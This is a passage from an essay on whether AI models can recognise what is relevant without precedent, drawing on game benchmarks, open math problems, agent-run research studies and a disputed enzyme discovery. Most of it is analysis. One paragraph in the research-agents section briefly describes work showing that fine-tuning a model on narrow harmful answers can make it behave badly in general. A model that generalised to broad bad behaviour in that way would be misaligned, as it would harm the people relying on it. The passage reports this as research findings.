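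It is also uncertain whether Astra was trained on similar games. Keeping the test games secret makes it less likely that a model has seen them, but 25 other games are public, and a developer could build thousands more in the same style. If a company trained a model on such games and rewarded it for winning, the test games would no longer be unfamiliar to it. Astra's high score would then still show that it can find out what matters by acting, but not that what it borrowed from human text was enough.

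Other harnesses show how much people can add to a model's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 95.3% on the public games for a "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize describes as human intelligence built into the harness. Someone who knows a game can build its solution into the software around the model, so a high score on public games may be largely due to the programmer. Tools alone aren't enough, since another entry that allowed memory and running code scored 5.2%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it doesn't show how Opus 5 would do without such help.

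Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but thought the key question was how robustly it can model new environments. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where answers can be checked. ARC Prize grants part of this, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals. GPT-6 Astra is also no longer OpenAI's newest model; by December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

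On this evidence, the boundary claim is false if it means that language models can't find out what matters without a close precedent. The claim could still be true of what they learn from people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's ability comes from human text and how much comes from training on outcomes.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are new tasks with an exact goal. People choose and state each problem, and a proof either works or doesn't. By definition, nobody has solved these problems yet, so the human baseline is zero, although some have had far more attention than others.

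In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published, so a model could not have read them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell without expert review whether such proofs are correct. Scientific American called the overall results lukewarm. One mathematician had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, and said ten would have been very surprising.

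By May, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, an internal OpenAI model had produced a much more striking result, a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found that some arrangements have more such pairs than he thought possible.

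This case is some evidence against the view that models can only repeat what people have found important. Existing writing contained the problem and Erdős's mistaken opinion about the answer, and a model that merely followed the best-known view would have tried to prove the conjecture. However, mathematicians also write about how to look for counterexamples, so the model could have learned its methods from them even though it didn't reach the answer they expected.

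In August, OpenAI published more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each of which solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but didn't report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the model had attempted 20 problems, its success rate would be 50%, and if it had attempted 1,000, the rate would be 1%. Either rate would show that a model can succeed without a published solution, but we would need to know the rate to judge whether one can rely on it to do so.

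Epoch AI, a research institute, designed a test that also counts failures. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a fixed list of 68 problems, open code for running the test and a budget of $300 per problem, so a full attempt by one system can cost up to $20,400. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems that were all open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

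Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows, so no one has to trust a persuasive argument. People still have to check that the Lean version of a problem matches the original. Using Lean also makes the test harder, because a model might identify what matters in a problem and find a proof that would convince a mathematician, but fail to put it into Lean. That failure would reflect ordinary difficulty and would not be evidence for the boundary claim.

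A problem can be open and still have plenty of precedent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that solutions range from near-copies of something in the literature to new uses of known results, and that it can be hard to tell where a solution falls in this range. If a proof combines two known techniques for the first time, its parts are familiar, but the model still had to recognise, among thousands of techniques, that these two were relevant. This is an achievement of the kind that the broad frame problem is about, but it doesn't show what the model would do if no known technique fitted.

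In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that the results without them could contain errors, so there may be fewer new theorems than manuscripts. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* briefly mentioned a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Claude. He had not yet examined the proof, so his mention of it is no reason to count the problem as solved.

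Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the results up to July as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. The results also support a narrower conclusion about relevance, that models can sometimes find what matters in a problem nobody has solved. As with the games, developers can train models on large numbers of proofs that a program checks, so success in mathematics may not come only from a sense of relevance inherited from humans.

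### Models that learned only from old text

To test borrowed relevance by itself, researchers need to know what a model could have borrowed. With most current models, they can only search for close matches to a task, and companies seldom release the training text. This is easier with a model trained only on text from before a certain date, because that text doesn't include anything people discovered or invented later.

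*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents such a model, called TypewriterLM. The car-wash question would suit it well because, by most accounts, the first car-wash business opened in Detroit in 1914. Its training text could still describe people taking a horse to the blacksmith, even when the blacksmith was next door. If the model answered that the car has to go too, it would have applied an old lesson to a new errand, whereas if it recommended walking, it would have made the borrowed mistake.

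The method works only if the training data contains no text from after the cutoff, such as a modern preface to an old book. The researchers checked this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how likely the model rated a description of each event together with its year, and events after the cutoff should be rated less likely. They also asked the model questions about the events. Correct answers show knowledge if the event came before the cutoff, but suggest a leak if it came after.

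Neither check is perfect. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, helped to select the events and scored the answers, so the test is biased towards events that today's models can recall. The researchers also point out that a model may have been trained on text about an event but be unable to recall it, so asking about the event would not reveal the leak.

Telling a modern model to forget is a much weaker method. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt stating that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a model playing a doctor in 1913 might avoid mentioning later discoveries but keep a modern sense of relevance, for example by treating a patient's smoking as more important than most doctors did then.

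A model trained only on old text may also do badly because there is less of that text, so a low score on later tasks would not be enough to support the boundary claim. The test would also need a second model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text but with no cutoff. Suppose the old model gets 60% of tasks from before 1913 right and 35% of later ones, while the modern model gets 70% and 65%. The old model drops by 25 points and the modern one by 5. Those 5 points roughly measure how much harder the later tasks are for any model, and the other 20 points of the old model's drop would come from having no precedent.

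The tasks would have to include every fact that a person in 1913 would have needed. Otherwise the old model might fail because it had never heard of a refrigerator, when the test was meant to show whether it could work out which food to eat first in a power cut once somebody had explained refrigerators. Researchers can't test people from 1913 for comparison, but they could describe a made-up device to people today and to a model, and see whether both ask about the same things.

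## What happens when someone must decide what is worth doing

In all of these tests, somebody had already decided that the task was worth doing. A model working on one of Erdős's problems has a question that mathematicians want answered, and Lean can check its proof. Someone who has to choose a problem has neither advantage, so choosing a question is a harder test of a model's borrowed sense of relevance than answering one.

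A fact can be relevant only once there is a task. A patient's medical history is relevant to treating his chest pain, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to spend its research money on chest pain or migraine. That decision depends on how much each condition matters to the people who have it, and on a guess about where research is likely to help.

Guesses about what is worth studying are hard to check. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) gives the example of an enzyme that biologists found in a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring. The enzyme later became the basis of PCR, a method of copying DNA used in many medical tests. Developers who train a model on outcomes can't wait years to find out whether a bacterium was worth studying. They could instead reward the model when its questions lead to papers that other researchers cite,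 but it might then just learn which subjects are in fashion.

Precedent is also one-sided, because journals mostly publish work on questions that somebody found important and that produced results, while failed projects and questions nobody asked leave little text. A model trained on papers should therefore be best at recognising questions that resemble past successes. People have this problem too, since a doctoral student often gets her first question from a supervisor and reads the same journals as everyone else.

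### Who chooses in practice

AI companies already use agents for much of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. But it adds that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

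This shows how OpenAI divides the work, not what its models could do. A company may keep such decisions for people because it has to answer for them, or because it hasn't tried anything else. The share of output is also a poor measure of who decides, because someone can cancel a project with thousands of lines of code in one sentence.

OpenAI also reported that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is closer to evidence about ability, but it doesn't show how often those interventions corrected a judgment about what mattered.

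### Agents with somebody else's question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested part of the ability to decide what is worth doing. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were submissions to a leading AI conference.

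The first question was whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and the agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the changes were harmless.

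The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave their two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

In the personality study, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the results did not extend to a set of ten. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model could score well just by repeating the vocabulary. The reviewer, David Africa, also couldn't see what anyone would gain from controlling traits through the weights, since by the paper's own account this worked no better than a rival method.

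In the other study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and claimed that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The alarm the agent recommended instead was very close to published methods.

Both agents gave up on their best ideas too soon. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The second rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of results on artificial data, and never looked for a seventh with the roughly 110 hours it had left. Both finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent.

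The agents' response to criticism is the best evidence about their sense of relevance. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews listed the fatal faults alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. So the agents had the relevant facts, as the models in Oka's city test did, but failed to see which ones mattered most.

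Some of this fits the inheritance view. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, as one would expect if both had learned from the same literature. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that the agents misjudged their time because they learned from people, who work much more slowly. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but hardly anyone has written about working like that. If this explanation is right, the agents inherited the mistake from people, but nobody has tested it.

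The ordinary difficulty of research could explain much of the rest. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and no human researcher tried to answer them in six days for comparison. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had made no progress.

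A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the question about tables and made many of the same mistakes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so not every agent leaves its budget unused. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and two questions are too few to show how agents perform in general.

One result did interest Africa. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without the bad behaviour. Africa thought this was significant only because it contradicted researchers' expectations. The agent's reviewer had dismissed what looks like the same result as almost true by definition. To see why it was worth reporting, the reviewer would have had to compare it with the field's expectations, which a model could in principle learn from the field's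 papers.

However, somebody else chose the questions. The agents only had to judge which data, methods and objections mattered to each question, and they did this badly.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Coming up with an idea is closer to choosing a question. In an earlier blind study by Si and colleagues, experts had judged a model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human experts. To find out whether such ideas also lead to better research, they recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) and assigned each of them an idea at random, written either by an expert or by a model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

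| | Models' ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work, the models' ideas scored 6.00 for effectiveness and the experts' ideas scored 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The models' ideas had clearly lost their lead, but they may not have been worse than the experts', because the difference between the later scores was not statistically significant when the analysis treated each idea as one data point.

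The model had apparently learned what makes an idea look promising to experts, and the experts who reviewed its ideas overrated them. The experts' own ideas held up better, perhaps because researchers remember many things they tried without success and never published. That would be a serious gap in what a model can inherit from papers. But the model's ideas may simply have been more ambitious and harder to carry out.

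Si and colleagues suggest using the results of finished experiments to improve later ideas. This slow kind of outcome training might teach a model which methods are likely to work, but it would not teach the model whether a working method is worth having. The study didn't test that judgment, because people had set the topics for the model's ideas.

### Whether models have the same ideas

A good idea is worth less to a field if every model proposes it. Si and colleagues' system wrote 4,000 short proposals on each topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. In the earlier study, only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct enough to keep.

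Pretraining alone should not narrow the range of a model's proposals, since a model that proposes each idea as often as the writers it learned from should vary as much as they do. Preference training can narrow it. Suppose researchers spread their proposals evenly over ten lines of work, so that two proposals chosen at random fall in the same line 10% of the time. If raters' preferences lead a model to choose one line 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the chance of a match rises to 0.55² + 9 × 0.05², or about 33%. Each proposal might be sensible, but a thousand copies of the model would neglect the same nine lines.

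*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of models' ideas with that of ideas in human papers, whereas most earlier work scored ideas individually. It cites a finding that models reviewing papers focus on technical soundness and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do. A model that judged its own ideas this way might discard the unusual ones first.

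People who take ideas from models may also become more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories higher on average when the writers had been offered ideas from a model, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without such help.

Published papers are an imperfect measure of how varied human ideas are, because funders and reviewers have already rejected many odd ones. Still, a field of researchers has an advantage over a single widely used model. Its members have had different teachers, illnesses, grudges and lucky accidents, so one of them may care about a question that the rest consider a waste of time.

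### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". This is a useful case because the disputed part is largely a judgment about what is important.

In *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, Goel (2026) reports that scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote a report on each.

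In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an enzyme. It recognised that they resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, though nobody yet knows what the system does. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but Claude seems to have recognised, as Goel points out, that the arrangement around it was significant.

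Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed that the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that it matched his team's work. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that his group had identified the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them. He had used Claude extensively for his research, and it had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators.

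Mestre says he can't prove that Anthropic used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he gives two possible explanations. Either information about his group's work reached the model in training, or Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand and guided the search more than they have suggested. He considers the second more plausible.

If the first explanation is right, Mestre's group had already judged the sequences important and the model repeated that judgment. If the second is right, the judgment came mainly from Anthropic's biologists. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist who was not involved, said in the Scripps News article that people at the top of their fields had guided the agents.

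By Anthropic's own account, people still made several of the decisions. They chose the family of enzymes to search and decided to test the result in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that, according to the company, the agents decided for themselves which leads to pursue between those steps. Gustavo Sudre, another outside scientist quoted by Scripps News, thinks this is a real change from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset, because the agents had to judge what was interesting.

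But the agent picked out the repeats at least partly because they looked like CRISPR, and biologists pay attention to that pattern because CRISPR turned out to be so useful. They had no such precedent when they first noticed CRISPR's own repeats. So even if Anthropic's account is correct in every detail, the agent largely borrowed its judgment of importance. A biologist who noticed the repeats today would be borrowing it too. Mestre says the new system is nothing like CRISPR. If so, the precedent drew the agent's attention to an interesting piece of DNA for the wrong reason.

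Other biologists were already close to this discovery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Knowing what became of the other 19 candidates would also help. If most were dull, the people who read the reports did much of the judging. The agents' full instructions and a record of Claude's training data could show which explanation is right, but none of the three gives a clear case of a model finding something important without precedent.

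### Moral situations without precedent

Further experiments may show whether an enzyme was worth studying. Moral questions rarely have such a test, and sometimes nobody has faced a similar situation before.

One argument is that a person can notice a new wrong because it hurts, but a model can only extend earlier concerns, so it will either treat the wrong as a case of an old one or overlook it.

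The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses a case that supports this argument. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor repeatedly made advances to her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could say only that she had left for personal reasons, and the officials turned her down. She and other women compared their experiences and found that many had been through something similar, which they called "sexual harassment". Earlier text included a great deal about men pursuing women at work, but much of it treated the matter as flirtation or a joke. A model trained on that text would probably have missed what was wrong, whereas the women knew something was wrong before they had a name for it.

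This is probably the best reason to think that stakes can matter for competence as well as for understanding. But not everyone who came to recognise the wrong had to suffer it. American courts later extended an existing principle by treating sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination, and many of the judges had presumably never experienced it. A model might also be able to apply an existing principle to a new harm once somebody had told it what was happening. It would not need to be able to suffer such harms, though it would depend on people to tell it about them.

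The usual reply to the argument is that people also reason by analogy and from principles. By the 1960s, for example, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Until then, a person with a beating heart was considered alive. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors could declare such a patient dead based on the state of the brain. Its members were also considering the need for organs, which is one reason the proposal remains controversial. They had no precedent for a patient on a ventilator, but their concerns about care, death and the needs of other patients were old.

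People and models both extend past concerns to new cases, so what matters is whether a model does this using the right feature of the case. A model that went by resemblance would judge the patient alive because the heart was beating. To do better, it would have to work out why a heartbeat had ever mattered and whether it still meant the same thing when a machine was doing the breathing.

In 2022, Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people and language models when it is acceptable to break a rule. In one story, a summer camp forbids children to cannonball into the pool because the splashes ruin the artwork in a nearby tent, but a child needs to jump in quickly to get away from a bee. Models predicted people's judgments better when prompted to work through questions about the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose. This suggests that even the models of that time could use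 a principle when told to look for one. It doesn't show that they would have looked for one without being told, and the situation in the story is a familiar one.

A model trained only on text from before 1913 would allow a stricter test. Researchers could describe a ventilator to it, explain what had happened to the patient's brain, and ask what the doctors should consider. They would have to score the considerations in its answer instead of its verdict, because people still disagree about the verdict. If those considerations included whether the patient could ever wake up, the model would have identified the important question without training on the later debate.

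Some practical choices would remain difficult even for a model that passed this test. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who had nobody else, and leaving to join the Free French forces. Both choices had plenty of precedent, and the student knew the reasons for each. Sartre thought no principle could settle the matter, and that the student would determine how much his mother mattered to him partly by what he did. A model could help him think through the consequences, but neither a model nor a friend could make that commitment for him.
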